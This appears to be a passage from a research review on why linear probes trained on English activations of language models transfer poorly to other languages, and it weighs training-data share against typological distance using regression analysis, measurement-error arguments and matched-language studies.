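*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) reports much smaller losses for linear probes that detect hallucinations. The researchers tested the probes on Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, and chose the best layer for each training language. At the last token of the answer, probes trained on English had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 in three models, and probes trained on Hindi had 0.96 to 0.99. Hinglish is an easier test than Hindi for an English-derived probe because it is partly English, but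 the Hindi-trained probes still did better in all six combinations of model and token position.

### Hindi and Urdu

Hindi and Urdu are useful to compare because their grammar is almost the same, but Hindi has more text online. If syntactic distance explains why English-derived probes fail, they should do about equally well on both languages, whereas if scarce training data explains it, they should do better on Hindi. Script is unlikely to favour either language, since neither uses the Latin alphabet.

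In XGLM, agreement probes failed in both Hindi and Urdu, although the model's training data contained about 2.5 times as many Hindi tokens as Urdu tokens. Hindi scored lower than Urdu, but their 95% intervals (0.29 to 0.46 and 0.34 to 0.52) overlap. Both failures could be due to the grammar the languages share, or to a fault common to their test sentences.

Hallucination detectors trained on English had a higher average AUROC in Hindi than in Urdu on all three sets of factual questions, by 0.02 to 0.06. This lead was inconsistent across models. Detectors that read the attention block did better in Urdu in seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set. Those that read the feed-forward network did better in Hindi in nine combinations and in Urdu in one, with two ties. On capitals, the attention-based detectors' lead in Hindi came entirely from Mistral-7B, where the detector scored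 0.54 in Hindi and 0.41 in Urdu. That model answered only 14% of the Urdu questions correctly, so there were few right answers to test the detector on.

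## How far regression can separate the two causes

Few pairs of languages are as close in grammar as Hindi and Urdu, so for most languages a researcher has to measure both the share of the training data and the distance from English, then use regression to estimate how much each contributes. In effect, this compares languages that differ in one factor but are similar in the other.

### How the two causes are connected

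In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, data share and distance each have an arrow to transfer, which here means how well an English-derived probe works on a language. They also affect transfer through two other variables, called mediators: tokenizer fertility and the model's competence in the language, or how well it understands and writes it. Scarce data and distance can both raise fertility. Competence depends on the amount of text and probably also on distance, because a model can reuse more of what it learned from English in a similar language.

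A language's share of the training data and its distance from English are also correlated, although neither does much to cause the other. Verb-final word order, for example, does not keep a language off the web. Including both factors in the regression removes the confounding from this correlation if both are measured accurately. Mediators need different treatment because controlling for them removes part of the effect under study.

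### Two correlated predictors

Let r₁ be the correlation of transfer with data share, r₂ its correlation with distance, and r₁₂ the correlation between share and distance. If all three variables are in standard deviations, the regression coefficient for share is

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

and swapping r₁ and r₂ gives the coefficient for distance, β₂. Here β₁ is the change in transfer that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in share among languages at the same distance from English. The term r₂·r₁₂ removes the part of share's correlation that distance could account for.

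Suppose that transfer correlates at 0.77 with share and −0.60 with distance, and that share and distance correlate at −0.60. Then

β₁ = (0.77 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.64

β₂ = (−0.60 + 0.46) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ −0.22

The raw correlations looked similar in size, but the coefficient for share is about three times as large as the one for distance. Share alone would explain 59% of the variation in transfer, distance alone 36%, and the two together 62%. Share adds 26 percentage points to what distance explains, while distance adds only 3 to what share explains. Regression cannot assign the other 33 of those 62 points to one cause or the other.

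Correlated predictors also make the estimates less certain. The variance inflation factor measures by how much:

VIF = 1 / (1 − r₁₂²)

In this example the variance inflation factor (VIF) is 1.56, so the standard errors are √1.56 = 1.25 times what they would be if training share and distance were uncorrelated. With 30 languages, the 95% interval for the distance coefficient would run from about −0.52 to 0.09, which includes both no effect and a large one. A researcher would need about 100 languages for an 80% chance of detecting a true coefficient of −0.22. In the brain-encoding study by Guo and colleagues, training proportion and typological distance had a correlation of 0.89 for English-dominant models. That gives a VIF of 4.8 and standard errors 2.2 times what they would be without the correlation.

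The choice of languages affects the coefficients as well as their precision. With the correlations of 0.77 and −0.60 held fixed, a different correlation between share and distance gives quite different results:

| Correlation between share and distance | Coefficient for share | Coefficient for distance | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.63 | −0.35 | 1.19 |
| −0.6 | 0.64 | −0.22 | 1.56 |
| −0.8 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 2.78 |

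Languages such as Japanese, which is distant from English but has plenty of training data, and Afrikaans, which is close to English but has less, weaken the correlation between distance and data. Including more such languages in the sample gives a regression a better chance of separating the two causes.

### Errors in the measure of data share

The formula assumes accurate measurements, but researchers usually estimate data share from a proxy. The proxy's reliability is the proportion of its variation that reflects the true share rather than random error. With a reliability of 0.6, every correlation that involves share shrinks to √0.6, or about 0.77, of its true value.

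Suppose now that only data matters. Transfer correlates at 0.8 with the true share, and share correlates at −0.7 with distance. Distance then has a correlation of 0.8 × (−0.7) = −0.56 with transfer despite having no effect on it. A regression on the true shares would correctly give coefficients of 0.8 for share and 0 for distance. With a proxy of reliability 0.6, the correlation of share with transfer drops to 0.62 and its correlation with distance weakens to −0.54, while distance keeps its full −0.56. The coefficients become

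β₁ = (0.62 − 0.56 × 0.54) / (1 − 0.54²) ≈ 0.45

β₂ = (−0.56 + 0.62 × 0.54) / (1 − 0.54²) ≈ −0.32

Controlling for a poor measure of a language's share of the training data removes only part of the effect of share, and some of the rest appears in the coefficient for distance. Adding languages makes this false result look more convincing. The p-value for distance would be about 0.07 with 30 languages but below 0.001 with 100. The reverse error also occurs. If only distance matters and the typological database is unreliable, share gets a false coefficient of 0.32.

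A researcher who knew the reliability could correct for it by dividing the two correlations that involve share by √0.6. But one who assumed it was 0.8 would still find a distance coefficient of −0.22. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.77 and −0.60, a reliability of 0.77 would be enough to produce the entire distance coefficient.

Errors of this size do occur. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, tested a proxy against the language shares disclosed for two models, BLOOMZ and EuroLLM. Their proxy was the token activation rate, the fraction of a tokenizer's vocabulary that appears in a sample of text in the language. For example, 3,000 Arabic sentences used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens available to one Qwen3 model, a rate of 1.63%. Across ten languages per model, the rate correlated with the disclosed shares as follows:

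| Model | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Linear correlation (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| EuroLLM | 0.67 | 0.42 |

If the disclosed shares are accurate, the proxy's reliability is the square of its correlation with them. The rank correlations then imply reliabilities of 0.59 and 0.44. Most regressions use the logarithm of data share, which raises the linear correlation for BLOOMZ to about 0.63. That implies a reliability of 0.40, so the invented value of 0.6 is, if anything, too high for this proxy.

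The disclosed shares may not be fully accurate either. The figures Qian and Scherrer list for EuroLLM add up to 113.5%, so at least one must be wrong. Ten languages is also a very small sample, so a single language can change the result. Removing Portuguese, which has the highest activation rate in BLOOMZ but makes up only 4.9% of its training data, raises the linear correlation from 0.50 to 0.75.

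These figures do not give the reliability of Common Crawl's language shares. The error in an activation rate is also not purely random, because the number of different tokens in a text depends partly on its script and morphology. An error related to distance can bias the coefficients in either direction, and correcting for random error does not remove that bias. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) uses an even coarser measure of data in its regressions, which is only whether multilingual BERT was trained on the test language.

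### Why controlling for a mediator can hide a cause

Suppose that data share affects transfer only by improving the model's competence in a language. Share correlates at 0.8 with competence, and competence correlates at 0.9 with transfer, so share correlates at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 with transfer. If a researcher includes both share and competence in the regression, the coefficient for share is

β = (0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0

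Data still matters, because it is the reason the model handles some languages better than others. Among languages the model handles equally well, more data makes no further difference.

A study of a different outcome shows how easily this can happen. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) measured how much more alike a model's repeated answers to a prompt are than answers from different people. Across 21 models and 12 languages, they regressed this gap on competence (measured by translation quality), tokenizer fertility, morphological complexity and the number of Wikipedia articles in each language. Competence predicted the gap under all three similarity measures, while the number of articles did not (p ≥ 0.13).

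The number of articles reached p < 0.05 only when Davey and colleagues standardised competence within each language. Doing so removes differences in competence between languages and leaves only those between models, so the number of articles can then account for whatever the removed differences had explained. Davey and colleagues do not consider the effect of resources robust either way. Their main regression shows that resources add little once competence is known, but resources could still have a large effect through competence.

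Controlling for competence can also bias the coefficient for distance. If a model handles two languages equally well but was trained on much less text in one of them, something else must have helped with that language, perhaps its similarity to English. Among languages the model handles equally well, those with less training data will therefore tend to be closer to English, even if data share and distance are unrelated overall.

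Fertility can hide part of the effect of data in the same way. When Yoo and colleagues added it to their persona regression for the 26 languages that put spaces between words, the coefficient for share fell from 0.828 to 0.649.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of maths problems in several languages, fits a regression that includes the logarithm of Common Crawl page counts, distance from English on 103 grammatical features, and fertility. It measures fertility as each model's deviation from the average for that language. If every tokenizer splits Telugu finely, the deviation is near zero for all the models. Resources and distance can then account for any harm from the fine splitting, while the fertility coefficient reflects only the differences between tokenizers on the same language. This keeps fertility from hiding the effects of resources and distance, but that coefficient no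 longer shows how much of those effects passes through tokenization.

### Counting languages rather than sentences or pairs

Standard significance tests assume that observations are independent, but languages often aren't. Five of Rahbar's seventeen languages are Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Catalan), which inherited much of their grammar and vocabulary from Latin. If probes work well on all five for the same reason, the results are closer to one observation than five.

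Measuring transfer between pairs of languages inflates the apparent sample size further. Seventeen languages form 272 ordered pairs, but each language appears in 32 of them. Badly written Turkish test sentences could distort all 32 results that involve Turkish. Because Turkish is also the most distant language in the sample, the distortion would look like an effect of distance.

Transfer scores that share a language are not independent, so the Mantel test shuffles languages instead of pairs. It starts with two tables, one of distances and one of transfer scores, each with a row and a column for every language. The researcher calculates the correlation between the tables, then shuffles the language names on one of them thousands of times, recalculating the correlation each time. If Turkish swaps places with Finnish, all of its scores move together, both as source and as target. The p-value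 is the proportion of shuffles in which the correlation is at least as strong as the original. Shuffling the 272 scores individually would break up the groups of related scores and make strong chance correlations seem rarer than they are.

Rahbar shows how much a correlation's statistical significance can depend on whether language pairs are treated as independent. In the steering experiment, which added agreement directions to the activations, the advantage of these directions over random ones seemed to shrink with linguistic distance (r = −0.22). Treating the pairs as independent gave p = 0.0006, whereas shuffling the languages gave p = 0.155. The correlation between distance and probe transfer was much stronger, and none of 10,000 shuffles of the languages produced one as strong.

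The Mantel test still treats all languages as interchangeable, even though shuffling them can separate close relatives such as Hindi and Urdu or scatter the Romance languages. It also does not control for confounding, so a low p-value shows only that transfer is related to distance or to something that varies with distance, such as each language's share of the training data.

Testing across languages gives less impressive but more trustworthy results than testing across individual answers. Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, had five models answer questions in English about passages that humans had translated into other languages. They scored 820,754 answers but calculated the correlation between resource class and performance loss from 16 languages. The correlation was −0.594 (p = 0.015), with an approximate 95% interval of −0.84 to −0.14. Fertility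 and non-Latin script had no conclusive effect, and the analysis did not include distance from English.

### Regressions that include both factors

No published study appears to have regressed the transfer of English-derived probes on both data share and typological distance. Rahbar's regressions use only distance. Boguraev and colleagues also leave data share out of their regressions, and they altered activations rather than probing them. Most regressions that include both factors predict how well models perform tasks, not how well probes transfer.

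Guo and colleagues included both linguistic distance and training proportion in their study of brain responses. How well the activations predicted those responses had a partial correlation of −0.34 with distance and −0.47 with training proportion. Taken literally, the second figure means that more training text went with worse predictions. This is the opposite of what they conclude, so they may have coded the variable in reverse. Their data also cover only three languages. Within a single model, an intercept and two coefficients can fit three languages perfectly, leaving no data to test the fit.

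Guo and colleagues tried to allow for this with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis 10,000 times on languages drawn at random with replacement. But only ten different combinations of three languages are possible, and three of these contain just one language, so they cannot show a trend. The researchers describe the effect of distance as a pattern that needs confirmation in at least ten languages.

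A much larger study used round-trip translation. Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation*, had models translate 1,000 English sentences into another language and back, five times each. Llama 2 did this for 26 languages and GPT-4 for 88. They compared the result with the original using BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, and BERT similarity, which measures closeness in meaning. Their regressions included the amount of training data, the average of seven kinds of distance from English, and the interaction between the two:

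| Model and score | Data | Distance | Data × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, BLEU | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2, BERT similarity | 0.013 | −0.017 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4, BLEU | 0.071 | −0.048 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4, BERT similarity | 0.135 | −0.067 | 0.055 |

Each coefficient is the change in score when its predictor rises by one standard deviation. The positive interactions mean that distance lowers scores less when a language has more data. For GPT-4's BERT similarity, the effect of distance is about −0.12 for a language with one standard deviation less data than average, and −0.01 for a language with one standard deviation more. If the same held for probes, distance would matter little for Japanese but a great deal for Telugu.

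Distance has the larger coefficient in Llama 2 and data in GPT-4, but this need not reflect a difference between the models. GPT-4's 88 languages include some with as little as 0.00005% of the training text, so they cover a much wider range of data amounts than Llama 2's 26. The language shares used for GPT-4 are also another imperfect proxy, because they come from the training data of GPT-3, an older model. The distance measure averages syntax with spelling, sounds and geography, so it cannot show whether grammar is responsible.

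All these effects have p < 0.001, but these p-values are weak evidence about languages in general. The test of training data in Llama 2 has 121,805 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the error. That is close to the number of translations, but the amount of training data takes only 26 values, one per language. The regressions adjust for differences between sentences but not between languages. If Llama 2 translates Korean badly for some unrelated reason, the analysis counts this as thousands of independent failures.

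We can estimate the consequences. The final Llama 2 dataset has about 4,760 translations per language. Suppose that a tenth of the variation that the regression leaves unexplained lies between languages. The true standard error for the effect of data is then larger by a factor of

√(1 + 4,759 × 0.1) ≈ 22

The reported t-value of 46 would drop to about 2.1, barely significant with so few languages. Adjusting for both sentences and languages would have avoided the problem. Davey and colleagues, for example, adjusted for both model and language because their measures of resources and morphology took at most 13 different values.

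Lin and colleagues used a different procedure to examine language family. They first fitted the scores to training data alone and then tested whether family explained what was left. This attributes to training data any variation that either cause could explain. In the example with coefficients of 0.64 and −0.22, fitting training-data share first and distance second would shrink the distance coefficient to −0.14.

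*Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* also adjusts for resources, along with differences in script, family and geography, before analyzing transfer between training languages. English was the best source language before this adjustment, and Marathi and Filipino were the best after it. English consistently lost its lead, but the language that replaced it varied between runs. The ranking of source languages therefore depends heavily on how an analysis adjusts for resources.

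Guo and Sasano, in *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?* (2026), tested six recent models on 37 languages that each account for more than 0.1% of Common Crawl pages. They measured syntactic distance from English with URIEL+ and resources by the logarithm of the page count. They then combined the two factors into a single index, choosing the weights that gave the highest correlation with performance. The index nearly always correlated with performance more strongly than either factor alone, and they conclude that the factors are complementary.

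Because they chose the weights on the same data, the index could not do worse than the better of its two parts. But the size of the improvement is informative. The best possible weighting gives the same correlation as a regression on both factors, so the published figures also reveal how strongly the factors correlate with each other. For round-trip translation, a correlation of about −0.14 fits all six models. Putting that value into the formula gives approximate regression coefficients:

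| Model and task | Correlation with resources | Correlation with distance | Combined index | Implied β, resources | Implied β, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, reading comprehension | 0.76 | −0.41 | 0.82 | 0.72 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, round-trip translation | 0.40 | −0.63 | 0.70 | 0.32 | −0.59 |
| Gemma-3-12B, reading comprehension | 0.28 | −0.60 | 0.63 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B, round-trip translation | 0.20 | −0.72 | 0.72 | 0.10 | −0.71 |

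Both factors matter, but their relative importance depends on the task and the model. In Llama, resources have the larger coefficient for reading comprehension and distance has the larger one for translation. In Gemma, distance has the larger coefficient for both. The distance coefficient for translation in Llama has a 95% interval of roughly −0.8 to −0.3 if the 37 languages are treated as independent. Many are related European languages, so the true uncertainty is greater.

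This is better evidence for an effect of distance than most regressions provide, because the two factors are almost uncorrelated. Error in the page counts, the proxy for training data, therefore biases the distance coefficient only a little. If only data mattered and the page counts had a reliability of 0.6, distance would get a false coefficient of about −0.05.

The correlation between data scarcity and linguistic distance is probably so weak because Guo and Sasano excluded every language with less than 0.1% of pages. This removed languages such as Swahili, Amharic and Telugu, which have little training data and are distant from English. Regression can separate the two causes fairly well among the remaining languages, but English-derived probes for harmfulness lose the most performance on the excluded ones.

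## Experiments and matched cases that separate the causes

Regression reveals little about languages that are both rare in training data and unlike English. Researchers can separate the two causes more directly by holding one fixed and varying the other. If they train a model themselves, they can change how much text it gets in each of two languages, or keep the amounts equal and change one of the languages. They can also alter a single feature of a language. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) did this with word order to study which orders models learn most easily. With existing models, researchers can look for matched cases, such as two languages with equal data shares but different distances from English, or two closely related languages, one with far more text.

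Most of these studies compared activations or predictions across languages and did not test English-derived probes.

### Copies of English

Two languages are at distance zero if they differ only in their symbols. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) made such a pair by copying English. They gave each of the roughly 16,000 tokens in their vocabulary a twin, then encoded each training passage either entirely in the original tokens or entirely in the twins. The two languages have the same grammar, meanings and word frequencies but no tokens in common. A model can learn that a token and its twin mean the same thing only from the contexts in which they occur.

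The researchers trained small models on 1.2 billion tokens of English books and varied the copy's share. They calculated token efficiency to test whether one language helped with the other. This is the number of tokens that a model trained on one language alone would need to match the bilingual model's perplexity in that language, divided by the number of tokens in that language that the bilingual model was trained on. The other language helped if the ratio was above 1 and hurt if it was below 1.

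If more text in a language always led to more transfer, an equal mix should have helped the copy most. Instead, its token efficiency was 0.89 in the equal mix and 2.08 when it made up only a tenth of the text. In the second case, 120 million tokens of the copy were worth about 250 million. Schäfer and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations for matching tokens in the two languages. They repeated the experiment with English and French, using translated sentences. The similarities below are averages over the model's twelve layers:

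| Language pair | Token efficiency of second language, 50/50 | Token efficiency of second language, 90/10 | Similarity, 50/50 | Similarity, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and its copy | 0.89 | 2.08 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| English and French, separate tokens | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| English and French, shared tokens | 0.88 | 1.27 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Cosine similarity between activations is often high even for unrelated text, so changes in it are more informative than its level. For the copy, the rise was large and occurred at every layer. The researchers also ran a test similar to probe transfer. They fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tasks in English only, and models with a more uneven mix were more accurate on the copy.

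These results contradict the idea that more data always means more transfer. Cutting the copy's text by four fifths made its activations more like those of English, but it also made the model worse at the copy, raising its perplexity from 26.1 to 32.8. A model can therefore get worse at a language while aligning it more closely with English. Similarity in grammar and meaning is also not enough for good alignment. In the equal mix, the embeddings of twin tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer) had an average cosine of only 0.02.

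Scarce training data could still explain the failures if a rare language benefits from a dominant one only when the model has enough text in the rare language to connect the two. Consistent with this, the embeddings of frequent tokens in the copy aligned better with their English counterparts than those of rare tokens did. The copy also made up 10% of the training text, while researchers usually call a language low-resource when its share is below 0.1%, so this comparison does not show what happens to a language like Swahili.

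Token efficiency also depends on when the text appears, not just on its total share. In one run, the copy made up 10% of the text in the first half of training and 90% in the second, or half overall. Its token efficiency was 1.18, compared with 0.89 when the mix was equal throughout. The number of languages matters too. With ten copies of English in equal amounts, token efficiency was about 1.7, perhaps because a small model lacks the capacity to learn each copy separately.

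The benefit of an uneven mix was much less clear for French. Its token efficiency rose but fell below 1 again with longer training, and its activations became hardly more similar to those of English. In the equal mix, letting the two languages share tokens raised the similarity from 0.65 to 0.71, a bigger change than from cutting French to a tenth of the text. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models this small rely on surface patterns, which English shares with its copy but not with French. English and French were the only real languages they tested.

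### Five languages in different proportions

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the shares of five real languages in the training text. They trained models of the same design, lowering English from 90% to 20% of the text and dividing the rest equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese, so that each of those four rose from 2.5% to 20%. They trained the tokenizers on equal amounts of text in all five languages, so English had no advantage in tokenization.

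The researchers then trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to break the model's computations into separate features. They scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the five languages, from 0 for a feature active in only one to 1 for a feature equally active in all. In the twelve-layer models, the middle layers had the most multilingual features in every mix, while features in the early and late layers were more language-specific. A model trained only on the four non-English languages had the same pattern.

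A model can therefore develop shared features without a dominant language, at least when it learns four or five languages at once. This fits the result for ten copies of English better than the result for two copies. But a feature can be active in all five languages even if the model doesn't represent a concept such as harmfulness along the same direction in each, so English-derived probes might still have done better in some mixes than in others.

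Arabic caused difficulties even with the balanced tokenizer, which still split many Arabic words into small fragments. The layers up to the third mostly reassembled these fragments into words.

### Bilingual models with equal data

The reverse experiment keeps the amount of text the same and changes the language. An earlier study found that models transferred grammatical patterns between English and Dutch or Spanish more reliably than between English and Polish or Greek. But those models had trained on less Polish and Greek. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) removed that difference by training 16 small models from scratch, four for each language pair.

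Each model trained only on its first language for the first half of training, then on either the second language alone or an equal mix of both. The researchers used the same schedules and number of tokens for every pair, and English was the first language for some models and the second for others.

Researchers tested for structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure that has just occurred. English can describe a gift as "the chef gives a hat to the swimmer" or "the chef gives the swimmer a hat", and Dutch has a similar choice. If a model represents the structure in a way that both languages share, a Dutch sentence of the first type should make the first English version more likely. For example, if the first version gets 60% of the two English versions' combined probability after a matching Dutch sentence and 50% after one with the other structure, the priming effect is ten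 percentage points. This method measures the model's predictions without a probe.

Priming was again more robust for Dutch and Spanish than for Polish and Greek. The contrast was clearest in models that switched entirely to the second language halfway through training and largely forgot the first. Among these, priming survived in all the Dutch and Spanish models but mostly disappeared in the Polish and Greek ones. Scarce data cannot easily explain the difference, because all four languages had the same amount of training text.

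It is less clear what kind of distance is responsible. Greek has its own alphabet, so it shares almost no tokens with English, and it forms the passive with a verb ending where English uses "is chased". Polish uses the Latin alphabet and builds its passive much as English does, but its priming was also weak, so script alone is an unlikely explanation. Polish and Greek both have rich morphology and freer word order than English. However, the test sentences varied by language. The Dutch ones covered gifts and possession ("the nun's egg", "the egg of the nun"), while the Spanish and Greek ones covered active and passive sentences.

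One model trained on English and Dutch, which are closely related, showed stable priming after only 4.9 million tokens of its second language, about 0.25% of the two billion tokens sampled for each language. Arnett and colleagues suspect that their Dutch data contained some English, which would have made the Dutch results look better. But the model showed no priming until its training on the second language began.

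Priming was also stronger when the model was predicting an English sentence, whichever language it had learned first. The researchers suggest that word order matters more in English, so a model is more sensitive to it there. Distance alone cannot explain this difference, just as it cannot explain the asymmetry of the Japanese probes in Olmo.

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) isolated grammatical transfer by training each model on one of four first languages, then freezing its internal layers while it learned English. Any advantage from those layers therefore had to come from the first language. The first language made a graded difference on artificially generated English sentences. On natural sentences, only English had a credible effect as a first language, and the estimate for German changed sign. The test on natural sentences may have missed a real effect because it had fewer items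 and each condition had only three training runs.

Matching the number of sentences also doesn't guarantee equal amounts of training data. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) trained a tiny English model on the same number of German or Finnish sentences. The German sentences contained more tokens, so the model took 170 training steps on German and 138 on Finnish. The activations for the two languages changed by different amounts, but with one run per condition and unequal training, this difference is weak evidence about the effect of linguistic distance.

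### Swapping the dominant language

In their study of brain responses, Guo and colleagues compared two models of the same size and similar design, Llama-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B. The brain data came from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French while in a scanner. For each language, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts brain activity from the model's activations for the same text, then tested it on parts of the story that they had held out. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows:

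| Model | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (mostly English) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Baichuan2-7B (mostly Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Llama-2 did best in English and Baichuan2 did best in Chinese. This rules out English being easier for any model to represent, or poor Chinese recordings, as the explanation. Guo and colleagues conclude that the differences come mainly from training data.

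But linguistic distance explains the reversal almost as well. Swapping the dominant language also changes the language from which distance should be measured. The distance between English and Chinese is the same in both directions, so each model should do poorly in the other's dominant language even if distance is the cause.

The French results could help separate the two causes, because French is slightly closer to Chinese than English is (a Grambank distance of 0.44, against 0.48). If distance were the cause, Baichuan2 should do slightly better in French. It did better in English, perhaps because it trained on more English text. But the raw correlations were 0.149 for English and 0.131 for French, with standard errors of 0.012 and 0.011, so the difference could be chance.

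XLM-R provides stronger evidence that linguistic distance does not prevent good representations. It scored almost equally in all three languages, although the distance between them was the same as before. However, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each language, so all these scores are within-language, and the distance explanation predicts losses only after transfer.

Guo and colleagues tested this too, by fitting the regression on people listening to one language and applying it to people listening to another. The resulting losses divide in the same way as the transfer loss of a probe:

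| Model and language pair | Within-language score | Score after transfer | Loss also present within the language | Loss due to fitting on the first language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, English to French | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| XLM-R, English to Chinese | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2, English to French | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2, English to Chinese | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
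| Baichuan2, Chinese to French | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Baichuan2, Chinese to English | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

In XLM-R, nearly all the loss comes from fitting the probe on English, and the loss is almost twice as large for Chinese as for French. The distance explanation predicts this for a model that represents every language well. In Llama-2, fitting on English lowers the score by about the same amount in both languages, and Chinese does worse mainly because its within-language score is low. But Chinese still loses a larger share of its within-language score than French does (38% against 26%). Baichuan2 has a higher within-language score in English than in French, but transfers better to French, which is closer to Chinese than English is.

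Training data may determine how well a model represents a language, while distance determines how much worse a regression performs when it was fitted on another language. But three languages are too few to establish this, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the transfer loss may also come from differences between the groups of listeners, who were scanned separately at three institutions.

Tokenization affected which layer best predicted brain activity. In XLM-R, the best layer was 15 for English and French and 18 for Chinese, which the tokenizer splits into more pieces. Controlling for fertility (tokens per word) removed about 60% of the average shift. In Baichuan2, whose tokenizer produces only 1.6 tokens per Chinese word, the best layer came earlier for Chinese than for English. A probe at the best English layer may therefore be too early for a language with high fertility.

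### French and Chinese in Llama 2

French and Chinese form a matched case within Llama 2. According to *Llama 2* (2023), 89.70% of the training data is in English, 0.16% in French and 0.13% in Chinese. Another 8.38% is classified as unknown language, which includes some program code.

Such a small difference in data share cannot easily explain why the model scored 0.70 in French and 0.50 in Chinese in the brain study. If the score depended only on the logarithm of the share, the fall from 0.85 in English to 0.70 in French, across a 560-fold drop in share, would imply a further fall of about 0.005 for Chinese, but the actual fall was 0.20. The recordings are unlikely to explain the gap, since XLM-R scored about the same on the French and Chinese ones.

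That points to linguistic distance in a broad sense, but not necessarily to grammatical distance. French shares an alphabet and many words with English. Llama 2's tokenizer splits French into 1.5 tokens per word and Chinese into 3.8, so fragmented words could account for some or all of the gap.

More languages could help separate these explanations. German, French, Swedish, Chinese, Spanish, Russian, Dutch, Italian and Japanese each make up between 0.10% and 0.17% of Llama 2's training data. Testing English-derived probes on these languages would vary distance and script while holding data share nearly constant, as Tiny Aya's mix does for Spanish, Dutch and Japanese.

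Researchers may also be able to find matched languages in models whose developers do not publish the language mix of their training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated each model's mix by generating 100,000 sequences with it and identifying their languages. For Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages agreed fairly well with the published one (Kendall correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for the two model sizes tested).

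### Related languages with unequal data

Thai and Lao are closely related, with similar grammar and much shared vocabulary, but Thai has far more text online. Vietnamese and Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, also belong to the same family, and Vietnamese has far more text. Script complicates the second comparison because Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet and Khmer has its own script.

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied all four languages, along with English, Chinese, Indonesian and Malay. They trained linear probes in one language and tested them in others, which most of the studies above did not do. The probes detect questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" as opposed to "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" GPT-4o translated the questions and linguists checked the translations.

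In Qwen2.5-7B, the English-derived probe's accuracy fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer, even at the layer where probes transferred best. Khmer was the hardest target for probes from every other language, including Vietnamese, which is related to it. Distance from English alone would not explain this, but scarce data or poor tokenization could make Khmer difficult for probes from any language.

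Lao fits the scarcity explanation less well. The model's own answers to questions with false premises scored 20% in Thai and Vietnamese, 8% in Khmer and less than 1% in Lao, yet probes transferred better to Lao than to Khmer. Thai text may have helped the model represent Lao without enabling it to answer in Lao, much as Mandarin seems to have helped EuroLLM with Cantonese.

Something similar may apply to harmfulness in Qwen2.5-14B. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that harmful and harmless texts separated better in Belarusian, a close relative of Russian (silhouette score 0.169), than in Yoruba (0.085), Tajik (0.065) or Bashkir (0.046). The score for English was 0.356.

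Xiao and colleagues also tried to repair the transfer without retraining the probes. Their simpler method adds a constant vector to the target language's activations so that their average matches that of the source language. The other fits a matrix that turns the activations of the target-language questions into those of their translations:

W = argmin ‖X_source − X_target W‖²

Corresponding rows of X_source and X_target hold the activations for the same question. Neither method uses the true or false labels of the target-language questions. Matching the averages improved transfer considerably, and applying the matrix nearly closed the gap to within-language accuracy.

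With the matrix, the best accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B was 88.3% for Thai, 86.6% for Lao and 88.2% for Khmer. With 1,200 test questions per language, these differences could be due to chance. A shortage of Lao and Khmer text has evidently not erased the distinction from the model's activations. The distinction seems to lie along other directions or to need another threshold, and a few hundred translated questions are enough to find the correction. These accuracies are slightly optimistic because they come from the best combination of source language and layer. The best source for Lao was Thai, a related language, while the best for Khmer was Malay, which is unrelated to it and uses the Latin alphabet.

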